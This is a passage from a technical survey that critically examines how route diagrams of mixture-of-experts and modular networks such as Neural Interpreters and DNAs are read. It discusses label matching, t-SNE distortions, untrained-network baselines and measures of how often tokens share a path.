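Even a shared layout depends on which tokens go into it. If one category had far more tokens than the others, its routes would largely determine the order. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by generating text with examples balanced across categories. A fourth panel with randomly chosen tokens would have been useful for showing how much bundling appears without any shared function.

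### Matching the labels

Gu and colleagues change the labels themselves. Starting with the first two layers, they count how often each pair of experts processes the same token, using all the experts in the top k. The entry C_ij is the number of tokens that use expert i in one layer and expert j in the next. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two groups, then finds the one-to-one matching σ that covers the most tokens:

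$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_i C_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

The second-layer expert that matches expert 1 gets the label 1, and so on. The procedure then matches the third layer to the relabelled second layer and continues this way to the last layer.

The one-to-one rule can produce weak matches. Suppose expert 1 shares 60 tokens with expert A in the next layer and 40 with expert B, while expert 2 shares 90 with A and 10 with B. Both experts share the most tokens with A, but only one can be matched with it. Matching 1 with B and 2 with A covers 130 tokens, while the reverse covers 70, so B becomes the new expert 1 even though most of the old expert 1's tokens go elsewhere.

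Relabelling lets us measure how often tokens "stay" with the same expert, which a change of layout alone does not. In the ordinary MoE model that Gu and colleagues trained, 62% of tokens keep the same top-1 label from one layer to the next, averaged over all neighbouring pairs. But the procedure chooses labels to make tokens stay, so this figure describes the best available numbering. The link between experts with the same label also weakens with distance, because in a 24-layer model expert 3 in the last layer is connected to expert 3 in the first only through 23 successive matches, and the two may share few tokens. Matching labels in neighbouring layers imply that the experts process many of the same tokens, but not that they do similar things.

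### Averaging over layers

Meaningful labels matter even more when a viewer combines layers. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes a toolkit that builds MoE models out of existing language models and includes a viewer for their routing. The viewer colours each token by its dominant expert, the one with the highest average weight across all the token's routing decisions. There can be several such decisions in one layer, because a feed-forward network in these models contains three matrix multiplications, called projections, and in some of the toolkit's models each projection has its own router. A token can therefore go to different experts within a single layer.

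In an ordinary MoE model, averaging the weights of "expert 3" over all layers would combine unrelated modules. Here the average makes more sense because each expert comes from the same source model in every layer. In one example model, one expert was trained on Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script, another on the same dialect in Latin script, and a third was taken from the base model. Later joint training may have changed what each expert does, though.

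The average still loses the order of the path. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.9 on the Arabic-script expert and 0.1 on the base expert in the first half of the layers, then the reverse in the second half. Both averages are 0.5, the same as for a token split evenly between the two experts in every layer. Users can partly recover the order by restricting the average to particular layers or projections.

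### What the lines leave out

A route diagram contains only what is in the routing table, which omits what each module computed. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token's vector has 2,048 dimensions, but a router with 128 experts can respond to at most 128 independent directions in it. Ye and colleagues point out that the selected expert receives the whole vector, including the part that cannot affect routing. Two tokens with identical routes and weights can therefore get different outputs from the same expert.

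The drawing also leaves out the size of each module's effect. An expert with a weight of 0.8 and an output vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.8. An expert with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 10 adds one of length 2, although its line is a quarter as thick. The red shading in the CAMNet drawings helps by showing a measure of activity, but strong activity does not guarantee a large effect on the answer. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an ordinary image network classifying a photograph of a sheepdog. The most strongly activated feature detects a ball, and the feature that detects a dog's head comes second. To find the features that matter for a prediction, Liu, Liu and colleagues combine activations with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.

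Finally, the lines don't show what an element receives from other elements through attention. In the digit network, each iteration has 335 routing weights but 22,445 attention weights per attention head. Routes in this network do limit which elements can interact, and the attention modules of Cowsik and colleagues also compare only the elements that the router sends to them. But a top-1 drawing can hide these limits, because two elements with different top-1 functions may share a weaker one. In a typical MoE language model, routes don't limit which elements can interact.

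The omission matters most for the CLS token that gives the digit network's answer. It starts with the same values for every picture, so all its information about the digit arrives through attention. Its path shows the functions applied to it at each iteration, but no line connects it to the patches that determined the answer.

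## What the Neural Interpreter diagrams showed across samples

In *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, Rahaman, Gondal and colleagues published one drawing of recorded paths, with a panel for each of three inputs. In the caption, they report "variations (but also similarities)" in how the samples' elements move through the network. In the main text, they make the stronger claim that the drawing shows that "the routing mechanism discriminates between samples". They discuss the drawing among their digit experiments, but they do not give the classes of the three inputs, explain how they chose them, or report any measure of how much the routes differ.

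### What three samples can support

Three samples can show that routes vary, since two with different routes are enough, but this is a weak claim. Routing weights depend on the exact values in each element's vector, so almost any two pictures produce slightly different weights, even in an untrained network. We would like to know how large the differences are and what they depend on.

Similarity is harder to judge because some of it is inevitable. The three CLS tokens take the same first step in every picture, and unrelated elements sometimes agree by chance. If each of the five functions is on top equally often, two unrelated elements share a top function at 20% of steps. If one function is on top 60% of the time and the other four 10% each, the figure rises to 40%. Two panels could therefore look fairly similar without having anything meaningful in common.

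"Discriminates between samples" could mean only that the routes differ, which repeats the caption. It could also mean that the routes differ according to some property of the samples, so that two pictures of a 7 have more similar routes than a 7 and a 2. Three samples are too few to establish this because they form only three pairs. If all three show different digits, no two share a class. If two show the same digit, that pair has a one-in-three chance of being the most similar by luck.

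### Clusters of inferred types

Rahaman, Gondal and colleagues also plotted the types of many elements, which are points on the sphere. The plotted network has two scripts with two iterations each, unlike the eight-iteration digit network. Each dot is an element, and its colour shows the function with the nearest signature. The dots form tighter clusters in the later iterations, which the researchers interpret as elements gradually developing a type.

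An appendix to the Neural Interpreters paper plots the routing to check whether certain samples go through certain functions, and compares this plot with one in which the routing stays fixed at its random starting values. The plot with fixed routing shows less structure and diversity, especially in later iterations. The paper concludes that training produces non-trivial routing patterns.

The comparison makes this better evidence than the drawing of three samples, because it suggests that the architecture alone does not produce the clusters. However, it is unclear whether the rest of the network in the fixed version was trained at all. If it wasn't, the clusters might come from the general effect of training on the elements' vectors, and learning to route might contribute little.

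The plots also don't show how routes vary across samples, because the colours represent functions. A cluster might contain background patches from every picture, or most of the patches from a single picture. Colouring the same dots by digit would have helped distinguish these cases.

The match between clusters and colours is also unsurprising, since elements with similar types usually have the same nearest signature. *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?* (2026) shows a similar match between two plots of the same images, one coloured by expert and the other by class, but treats it as qualitative because the expert assignments are not independent of how the classes cluster.

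### What a t-SNE plot preserves

All these plots use t-SNE, a method for placing points from a space with many dimensions on a flat page. For each point x_i, it converts the distances to the other points into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_k-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The method chooses σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the dots on the page until their neighbour probabilities match those of the original points as closely as possible.

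Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that strongly and weakly separated clusters can produce identical plots. For example, suppose members of the same group are a distance of 1 apart and members of different groups are 3 apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.44. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

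Even so, the clusters in the type plots may well be real. The general construction can need almost as many dimensions as there are points, while types have at most a few dozen. Bergam and colleagues also review earlier proofs that t-SNE displays clusters when they are sufficiently well separated.

The claim that clusters *tighten* is less secure, because it compares the spread of dots across panels, and t-SNE adjusts its scale to the data in each panel. Comparing panels across scripts adds another problem, since the second script's panels show points on a different sphere, coloured by different functions.

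A more direct check would measure separation in the original type space. The silhouette score does this by comparing a point's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

$$S = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

In the example above, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, even though the plot could stay the same. Computing the score at every iteration, for both trained and fixed routing, would show whether types become more clustered.

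### Good accuracy with a single function

Rahaman, Gondal and colleagues also trained 100 networks on the digit pictures with randomly chosen settings, including the number of functions, which ranged from one to five. Networks with five functions performed consistently well. Most networks with one function failed, but some performed well.

With one function, the normalised routing weight is almost exactly 1 if an element is within the cut-off and 0 if it isn't. The route diagram would therefore be the same for every input, unless some elements fell outside the cut-off and skipped the function. A network can evidently classify these digits well with little or no variation in its routes, so a five-function network's high accuracy is not evidence that the variation in its routes is useful.

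The failures don't show that varied routes are necessary, either. Extra functions may help partly by making important elements less likely to drop out at the start of training. The cut-off τ ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 in these runs. At τ = 1, a random type has a 50% chance of missing a single random signature, but only about a 3% chance of missing all five. A CLS token that matches no signature cannot take in any information about the picture during that script.

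For each of the three sources of digits, the researchers examined the best 10% of the same runs, which is only ten networks. The cut-off and number of type dimensions that worked best differed slightly between plain handwritten digits and the two sources with cluttered backgrounds. The researchers speculate that a network has to suppress clutter by sending noisy patches through similar functions, which would make a large type space less desirable. They base this on accuracy, as they do not report the routes of background patches.

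### A test of variation across samples

Rahaman, Gondal and colleagues could have tested the stronger reading of "discriminates" with the network they already had. The test needs a distance between the routes of two pictures, A and B. One option is

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{67\times 8}\sum_{i=1}^{67}\sum_{t=1}^{8}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{u=0}^{5}\left|C^A_{uit}-C^B_{uit}\right|$$

where C_uit is the weight of function u on element i at iteration t, and u = 0 stands for skipping, with a weight of 1 when nothing matches. The distance is 0 if all the weights are equal and 1 if the pictures never use the same function for the same element. An element with weights of 0.80 and 0.20 in one picture and 0.50 and 0.50 in the other contributes 0.30 at that step.

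The formula compares patches at the same position in the two pictures, because otherwise a background patch at the edge of one might be compared with part of a digit in the other. The pictures should also be free of the random distortions used in training, which can move the digit.

With 100 pictures of each digit, 49,500 pairs show the same digit and 450,000 show different digits. The result of interest is the gap between the two groups' average distances. Shuffling the labels among the pictures many times shows how large a gap arises by chance. The shuffling should stay within each source, because house numbers and handwritten digits look so different that their routes might differ for reasons unrelated to the digit.

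Similar pixels can also produce similar routes without any learning, so the test should include an untrained copy of the network. The possible outcomes have quite different meanings:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nearly all distances are close to zero | Routes barely depend on the input |
| Distances are large, but the gap is no larger than with shuffled labels | Routes vary, but this measure finds no link to the digit |
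| The gap is equally large in the untrained network | Similar pixels produce similar routes, and training adds little |
| The gap is clearly larger after training, across seeds | Training makes routes follow the digit more closely |
| The gap grows in only some training runs | The result depends on the random seed |

Even a larger gap after training could come from the patches' own pixels. The black corners in images of plain handwritten digits can test this, because these patches are identical across pictures. If their later routes differ by digit, the network must be routing them according to their surroundings.

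If the test is repeated over training seeds, routes can't be matched by function number, because function 2 in one network has no connection to function 2 in another. But the average distances between routes for the 45 pairs of different digits can be compared between networks. This would show whether the routes for 3 and 8, if unusually close in one network, are also close in the others.

Results from another architecture suggest that such agreement isn't guaranteed. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of a network on 82 cognitive tasks, changing only the random seed. Each of the network's three layers had a small expert, a larger expert and an option to skip. They scored each task by how heavily its routes used the larger experts. The average correlation of these scores between copies was only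 0.03. Adding a training penalty for using larger experts raised it to 0.15, and easing that penalty on tasks the network performed badly raised it to 0.71. The score measures only the size of the experts used, so two routes can have the same score and still differ, but the result still shows that a routing pattern in one trained network may be absent from another.

### Related tests in other networks

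No one seems to have published a repeat of the three-sample drawing, but several papers have made parts of the comparison on other models. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) comes closest to the proposed test. Avinash gave a language model 80 prompts, 20 each of code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and counted how often each of the 64 experts ran in each of 16 layers for each prompt. The average similarity between these counts was 0.84 for prompts in the same category and 0.62 for prompts in different categories. Simulated random routing with the same total activity in each layer gave a similarity between the two. A simple classifier identified the category from a prompt's counts with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

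This is good evidence that routing in that model varies with the kind of prompt. But code and stories use different words, so the routes could reflect vocabulary more than the task. The counts also leave out the paths of individual tokens, and Avinash tested only one model.

In image models, routing is also linked to class. In one run of *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?*, five of eight experts specialised clearly by class on a ten-class photo collection. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) plots average routing weights by class and separately by patch position, which helps to show whether position could explain a pattern. But these averages don't show how much routes vary within a class. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that an expert gets half the weight on every picture, or all the weight on half the pictures and none on the rest.

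Listing the experts that an image uses would reveal even less. In a vision transformer with eight experts per layer, *Mixture of Experts in Image Classification* (2024) finds that an average of seven contribute to each image. Experts still align with classes, but each often covers several scattered classes, so its role is hard to define.

Artificial data allows a stricter test because it is known how the modules should divide the work. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated each example with one of several rules and gave the network one module per rule, so ideally each module would learn a single rule. As in the digit experiments, networks could perform well without specialising neatly. Those trained in the usual way often specialised poorly but still slightly outperformed networks with a single module.

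In *Neural Attentive Circuits*, Rahaman and colleagues also examined variation across samples, this time with graphs of which modules can communicate. One version of their model generates a graph from a sentence, then uses the modules to judge whether the sentence is true of two photographs. The graphs differ between sentences, but all the ones they drew have two large, densely connected groups of modules. A t-SNE plot of the graphs from one trained model shows clusters for different kinds of reasoning, such as exact counting and spatial relations.

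The clusters could reflect wording as much as reasoning, because Rahaman and colleagues wrote the test sentences from templates. Every exact-counting sentence begins "There are exactly". When they plotted the same sentences using the pretrained text model that supplies the network's input, the sentences grouped mainly by object, such as "ball" or "dog". The generated graphs therefore do not simply copy the most visible grouping in that model, but the template words could still have affected them. The network judged about 64% of sentences correctly, the same as a model without sentence-specific graphs.

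## Networks in which an element can visit modules in any order

A Neural Interpreter reuses its functions within a script, but each new script has a new set. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik and colleagues instead build networks, called DNAs, with a single pool of modules. After one or two fixed opening layers, an element can go to any module at any step. The researchers trained DNAs on photographs and on text. They also traced paths in an untrained network and compared separately trained networks, two checks that the three-sample drawing of the Neural Interpreter lacked.

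### A shared pool with one router per step

Each module in the main models is a complete transformer block, with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Every step has its own router, which reads the element's vector h, gives each module in the pool a weight ρ_i and keeps the k modules with the highest weights. If T is the selected set and M_i(h) is the output of module i, the new vector is

$$h^{(s+1)} = h^{(s)} + \sum_{i \in T} \rho_i \left[M_i(h^{(s)}) - h^{(s)}\right]$$

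A transformer block already adds its input to its output, so without the subtraction the old vector would count more than once. For example, suppose an element has the vector (4, 2) and a single selected module with a weight of 0.5. If the module returns (6, 1), its change is (2, −1), and the new vector is (5, 1.5).

Some pools also contain identity modules, which return their input unchanged. For these modules the term in brackets is zero, so an element sent only to identity modules skips the step. During training, a bias on the identity modules' scores rises by a small fixed amount when too few elements skip and falls when too many do. This bias controls the average skipping rate, but the routers still determine which elements skip.

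Cowsik and colleagues left out load balancing to see what structure the networks would develop without it. Some modules were used much more than others, but few went unused.

Elements attend only to elements that are at the same module at the same step. If 40 of an image's 196 patches go to module 3, that module makes 40 × 40 = 1,600 comparisons per attention head, while full attention would make 38,416.

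This restriction also avoids matching queries from one attention module with keys from another. Each module makes queries and keys with its own matrices, so those from different modules may not be comparable. Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, found that mixing them made training unstable and harmed performance. Their any-order language model instead routes text in windows, usually of 128 tokens, and sends every token in a window to the same block, so each path belongs to a window. The router uses only earlier windows (or, for the first window, the first token), so the path mostly reflects the text before that window.

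*Mixture-of-Modules* (Gong, Lv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier any-order design, routes each token separately. It adds together the query and key matrices of the selected attention modules, so tokens are compared using the same combined matrices only when their selections agree. Its routers also have a memory of earlier choices, whereas a DNA router uses only the current vector. When Gong and colleagues trained the whole system from scratch, the modules became so similar that different paths through them would mean very little. They avoided this by first training an ordinary transformer and then using its parts as the pool of modules. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) suggests that the layers of ordinary transformers can work as modules even without special training.

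### What patches on the same path look like

The vision DNAs classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They average the final vectors of all 196 patches instead of using a CLS token. The top-1 network has one fixed block, then 11 routers that each choose from a pool of 18 blocks. That allows 18¹¹ (about 6.4 × 10¹³) paths. The 50,000 validation images contain only 9.8 million patches, so every patch could in principle have its own path.

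In practice, the first five routers send nearly every patch the same way regardless of the input. Only the other six send patches in meaningfully different ways, which reduces the number of paths to about 18⁶, or 34 million. Repeated paths are therefore less surprising than they would be if all eleven routers varied.

Cowsik and colleagues ranked the paths by how many validation patches follow them and displayed 60 random patches from each of four paths. The fifth most common path collects edges from many kinds of image, and the fifteenth collects areas of flat colour. Rarer paths collect more specific things, such as pieces of brass instruments (path 775) and pieces of jigsaw puzzles (path 941).

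Although the patches were a random sample, the four paths were not, so it is unclear how many of the other paths have such a recognisable theme. A rare path could also look coherent because most of its few patches come from a handful of similar photographs. Counting the photographs that each path's patches come from would show how often this happens.

In images with a clear object, some groups of patches with the same path trace the boundary between the object and its background. This is harder to explain by position alone, since the boundary is in a different place in each image. But boundary patches share a sharp change in colour or brightness, so a network could group some of them without representing objects.

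### The same analysis without training

Path frequencies in the trained DNAs roughly follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of the path at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β for some constant β. If β is 1, a tenth as many patches take the 100th most common path as take the 10th. Cowsik and colleagues found a power law in a randomly initialised DNA too, so it is not necessarily a sign that training has organised the paths into a few general-purpose routes and many specialised ones.

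Very simple random processes can produce power laws. Perline (2015), in *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent*, analyses a classic example in which a monkey types at random and each press of the space bar ends a word. With 26 equally likely letters and an 18% chance of a space, each extra letter makes the number of possible words 26 times larger and each word about 32 times rarer. Word frequencies are then close to a power law with an exponent of −1.06, much like Zipf's law in real languages. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) calls the random-text model "a kind of null hypothesis" for Zipf's law.

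The comparison with paths is imperfect because every path in the top-1 network has the same number of steps. If all modules were equally likely at each step, all paths would be equally common, but uneven choices are enough to create a long tail. If each of 11 routers picked among three modules with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, without looking at the input, the most common path would have about 0.36% of the patches, and the rarest would have one in 100 billion. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) finds that limiting the length of random words produces a hybrid between a power law and a lognormal distribution, the kind that comes from multiplying many random factors. Over a limited range, this hybrid can look much like a power law.

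The untrained DNA also groups similar patches together. Patches on the same route were often nearly identical, with the same colours and simple patterns. Cowsik and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and attribute it to the way they set the starting weights, which keeps similar inputs similar as they pass through the layers.

Simple geometry shows how random routers can do this. If a router chooses between two modules using random weights, its choice depends on which side of a random plane the element's vector lies. Two vectors separated by an angle θ (in degrees) get the same choice with probability

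$$P(\text{same module}) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{180}$$

Suppose there are 11 such routers and, for simplicity, the vectors do not change between steps. Two patches 10 degrees apart share the whole path about 53% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for patches 60 degrees apart and 0.05% for perpendicular ones. The path therefore sorts patches by similarity even without training. This principle, called locality-sensitive hashing, is also used in computer science to find similar items quickly. *A Theoretical View on Sparsely Activated Networks* (Baykal, 2022) uses it as a mathematical model of sparse routing.

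Trained routers have the same property. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that a standard router multiplies the element's vector by a matrix P. For any two elements a and b, the router's scores then satisfy

$$\lVert P h_a - P h_b \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_a - h_b \rVert$$

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Elements with nearly the same vector must get nearly the same scores. The reverse does not hold, because P can ignore differences between vectors. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this bound and find the expected pattern in five MoE language models. They conclude that specialisation comes from how the network arranges its vectors, and that the routing mechanism merely follows this arrangement.

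Similarity among patches on a path is therefore not evidence of learned routing, but the kind of similarity could be. In the trained network, common paths group edges from photographs that otherwise look quite different, whereas the untrained network mostly groups patches by superficial appearance. Cowsik and colleagues judged this by eye, and the comparison is not entirely fair, because the untrained example comes from a network that selects two modules per step, while the trained examples come from one that selects a single module. Patches must match on twice as many modules to share a path in the two-module network, so its paths would tend to contain more similar patches even if training made no difference.

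| Finding in the trained vision network | Untrained network | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| Path frequencies follow a power law | Also a power law | No evidence of learning |
| Patches on a path look alike | Also alike, often nearly identical | No evidence of learning |
| Common paths group edges or flat areas from varied images | Groups by superficial appearance | Training probably changes what paths group |
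| Some paths follow object boundaries | No comparison reported | Unclear |

Another useful control would be to train the modules but leave the routers at their random starting values. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared frozen and learned routers in an MoE language model and found that they assigned texts to experts in similar ways. That model routed whole sequences, so the result may not hold for individual patches, but it shows that routes can be structured even when the router is untrained.

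### Rebuilding an image from its routes

To find out what routes reveal about an image, Cowsik and colleagues tried to work backwards from them. They recorded the modules selected for every patch of a photograph, then started again from noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was likely to make the same selections. The quantity to maximise was

$$O_S = \sum_{s \le S} \; \sum_{t} \; \sum_{i \in T^{*}_{s,t}} \rho_i^{(s,t)}$$

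where T*_{s,t} is the set of modules that the original patch t used at step s, and ρ is the weight that the router gives them for the new image. The original selections stay fixed throughout. Each of the 2,048 rounds of optimisation changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the total.

The results contain recognisable objects in roughly the right places. The procedure produced three peppers from the routes of a photograph of three peppers, and it also rebuilt a dog and a bird against grass. Varying S shows when the information appears. Matching only the first three steps produces edges, and steps four to six add patches of light and dark. The object appears quite suddenly at step seven, and the remaining steps refine details such as texture and the arrangement of an animal's body parts.

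For the top-1 network, a full set of routes contains at most 196 × 11 × log₂ 18, or about 9,000 bits. This is roughly 1.1 kilobytes, while the uncompressed pixels take up about 150 kilobytes, so the routes cannot specify the whole picture. Much of the detail must come from the trained network, which the optimisation uses at every round, and from the rules that keep the image smooth and natural-looking. Another image that follows the same routes might look noticeably different.

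Some features of the original disappear. Yellow peppers become pink, and a black dog becomes white. Cowsik and colleagues take this as evidence that the routers respond to meaning more than to colour. But their procedure randomly shifts the image's colours in every round, which makes the overall colour hard to recover whether or not the routes depend on it. The network was also originally trained on images with random colour changes. Repeating the reconstruction without the colour shifts would help separate these explanations.

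Cowsik and colleagues also rebuilt images from one group of patches at a time, where all the patches in a group follow the same route. The routes alone recovered only general qualities, such as the whiteness of a dog or the texture of cloth. Adding the group's original pixels made the result much more detailed. Given the patches around the edge of a hummingbird, the procedure filled in the bird and some of the background. Given part of a shirt, it spread the colour across the rest of the shirt but not onto the dog below. They suggest that routing has a lot to do with separating objects. However, the outline of a bird already gives a good deal of information about what belongs inside it. Combining the same pixels with routes from a different image would show how much the routes contributed.

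Repeating the whole experiment on an untrained DNA would also be useful. Random routers preserve similarity between patches, so their choices must contain some information about the image, but the optimisation might produce matching textures without any objects.

Researchers can measure recovery more precisely with text, because a guessed token is either right or wrong. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to recover text from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected, without access to the experts' weights or outputs. On 32-token passages that were not in its training data, the decoder identified 91.2% of tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that looked at each token's route separately identified 63.1%. The difference shows how much the routes of neighbouring tokens help, which they do partly because ordinary text is predictable.

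Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that a token's route carries at most 206 bits of information. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so a route could easily encode both the token's identity and information about its context. This makes routes a privacy risk. It also weakens the case for treating them as explanations, because a route detailed enough to identify the input may be little more than another encoding of it.

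### Paths in text

The language DNAs are about the size of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with roughly 400 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues trained them on 21 billion tokens of educational web pages. The top-1 version has two fixed blocks followed by 22 routers and a pool of 36 blocks. Its validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 2.754, slightly worse than an ordinary transformer's 2.720. The top-2 version had a lower loss than both, at 2.674.

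The first router groups similar tokens. Cowsik and colleagues traced two paragraphs, one from Wikipedia's article on neural networks and one they wrote that often repeats words for meals. In both, punctuation went to module 27 and word fragments to module 29. In the Wikipedia paragraph, plural nouns went to module 1 and verb forms to module 10. Module 9 evidently does not handle a single topic, since it received words related to neurons in one paragraph and "breakfast", "lunch" and "dinner" in the other.

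Repeated words are weak evidence, because even a random router would tend to send copies of the same word to the same module. Grouping "breakfast" with "dinner" is more interesting, since the two words are spelled differently and an untrained network would give them unrelated vectors. But training could bring their vectors together without changing the router, and a router that responds smoothly to its input would then group them.

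Whole paths are harder to describe. The second most common path contains tokens at the ends of sentences, and other common paths contain linking verbs or words for human activities. The path at rank 16,384 contains distinctive adverbs. But common words also appear on very rare paths, such as those at ranks 32,768 and 65,536, where one might expect technical terms. Cowsik and colleagues suspect that these words take unusual routes because of their context, but they did not test this by placing the same word in different sentences.

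Wang and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind in gpt-oss-20b, using the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about coding. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. This supports the suggestion that context can give a common word a rare path, though the architecture is different and there are only a few examples.

Broader properties of a text are easier to find in routes. Rahmani and colleagues trained their window-routing model on equal amounts of text in ten languages and plotted the sequence of blocks each window used. The languages formed fairly distinct groups, and those written in the Latin alphabet were close together. The groups separated gradually during training, which suggests that the architecture alone did not produce them. As with Avinash's prompts, though, shared vocabulary could explain much of the grouping.

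In another experiment, they trained the model on a mixture of safe and harmful web text without labels, then tried to predict the labels from the router's probabilities. A simple linear predictor scored a harmful window above a safe one about 92% of the time. To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels for a smaller predictor, and its average performance fell from about 88% to chance. These results show that the routes contain information about harmfulness. Unlike the untrained-network test, the shuffled-label control does not show how much of that information an untrained router would also pick up.

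They also taught the model five ways of solving sudoku puzzles and five of solving mazes. When they later forced it to follow the typical path for one method, it used that method almost every time. In training, however, only the router received the label that named the method, so the label could affect the first steps of the answer only through the route. The experiment shows that a path can encode a choice of strategy if the design requires it to, but ordinary training may not separate strategies by path so neatly.

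### Skipping and reusing modules

Identity modules let researchers measure how much computation each input receives. Cowsik and colleagues did this for the top-2 vision network, which skips about 25% of the time, by counting the working modules on each patch's ribbon and averaging over the image. Images that received the least computation were visually simple and often had no clear object, while those that received the most were full of texture and boundaries. Among individual patches, flat areas also received less computation than detailed ones.

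The amount of computation varied less for text, and most documents received about the same amount. Those that received less included web code, lists of links, bibliographies and text in scripts the model had barely learned, such as Arabic and Greek.

The language model did no better than a simpler alternative, even though its routes varied in a way that looks to a human reader like a sensible way to save computation. With 30% skipping, its validation loss was 2.784. An ordinary transformer with 30% fewer layers reached a lower loss of 2.772 and also scored higher on all six multiple-choice and word-prediction tests.

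Elements can also visit the same module more than once, as in the path [3, 7, 3]. On average, repeat visits account for about 25% of the parameters used in the top-1 vision network and 15% in the top-2 network. Cowsik and colleagues describe this as a tendency to share parameters, but random choice would also produce repeats. If a patch chose uniformly at random from 18 modules at each of 11 steps, about 24% of its visits would be repeats.

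The variation between images is more informative than the average. Images that caused a lot of reuse in the top-1 network tended to do the same in the top-2 network, even though the networks had different pools and numbers of modules. These images usually lacked a clear object, and the networks often reused a module that nearly all the patches visited, so attention covered the whole image. This agreement suggests that reuse depends partly on the image, not only on the particular training run. The agreement could still reflect a simple visual property, since patches that look alike will tend to take the same route in any network. Comparing two untrained networks would show how much agreement arises that way.

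Reuse and skipping were unrelated in the top-2 vision network, so images that needed little computation did not consistently need fewer distinct modules.

The language models gave a different result. Cowsik and colleagues compared a top-2 network that could skip modules with one that could not. The network without skipping reused about 50% of its modules, well above the roughly 26% expected from uniform random choices, and the network with skipping reused about 23%. But documents with high reuse in one network did not tend to have high reuse in the other, and no feature of the text seemed to predict reuse. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that reuse in language DNAs is "most likely random".

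"Random" here means that reuse does not follow any property of the text that both networks respond to. Each network still routes a given document the same way every time, apart from small numerical differences. The result comes from a single pair of networks, and the ability to skip may have changed which documents lead to reuse. Two language networks that differ only in their random seed would make a cleaner comparison.

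Cowsik and colleagues trained four further DNAs, two for images and two for text, in which attention and feed-forward parts were separate modules that the network could combine freely. All four used more attention modules in the early steps and more feed-forward modules later. Separately trained networks can therefore share a general order of operations even when they differ in which inputs revisit a module.

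## How often elements share a path

Two tokens may go to the same expert in one layer and to different experts in every later layer, so whether they "share a path" depends on how much of the path is compared. Researchers also use "consistency", "stability" and "overlap" for quite different comparisons, so the numbers are hard to interpret without definitions of the measures.

### Counting and comparing paths

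Suppose T tokens pass through a network and n_e of them take path e. The simplest measure is U, the number of distinct paths that at least one token takes. Path entropy also takes account of how common each path is:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{e:\,n_e>0} \frac{n_e}{T}\log_2\frac{n_e}{T}$$

The result is in bits, and 2 to the power Ĥ gives the effective number of paths, meaning the number of equally common paths that would have the same entropy. Cumulative coverage is the share of tokens on the K most common paths:

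$$C(K) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{K} n_{(r)}$$

where n_(r) is the number of tokens on the path at rank r. If eight tokens split 4, 2, 1 and 1 over four paths, the entropy is 1.75 bits, the effective number of paths is about 3.4, and the top two paths cover 75% of the tokens.

These three measures pool all the tokens, so they can't separate variation between elements, samples and contexts. That requires comparing chosen pairs. For two sets of experts, A and B, the usual measure is Jaccard overlap:

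$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of eight experts that have seven in common score 7/9, or 0.78, because nine different experts appear in total.

For paths with one module per step, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, define path agreement as the share of the L steps at which two paths match:

$$a(P,P') = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[P_l \neq P'_l]$$

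The paths [3, 7, 3] and [3, 7, 5] have an agreement of two thirds. Kroeger and Bindschaedler use this measure to compare an input's path before and after a small change. Their networks have no routers, so the researchers group each layer's activations into clusters and record the cluster nearest to the input at each layer. The resulting path is a summary they construct, and it plays no part in the network's computation.

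| Comparison | Variation it captures |
|---|---|
| Distinct paths, entropy or coverage over a whole dataset | Elements, samples and contexts mixed together |
| Jaccard overlap of two tokens in one text | Between elements |
| Jaccard overlap of the same token in two texts | Between contexts |
| Average routing weights of two texts | Between samples |
| Path agreement before and after a change to the input | Sensitivity to that change |
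| Jaccard overlap of one token's experts in neighbouring layers | None of these, since it involves only one token |

### Six million paths for seven million tokens

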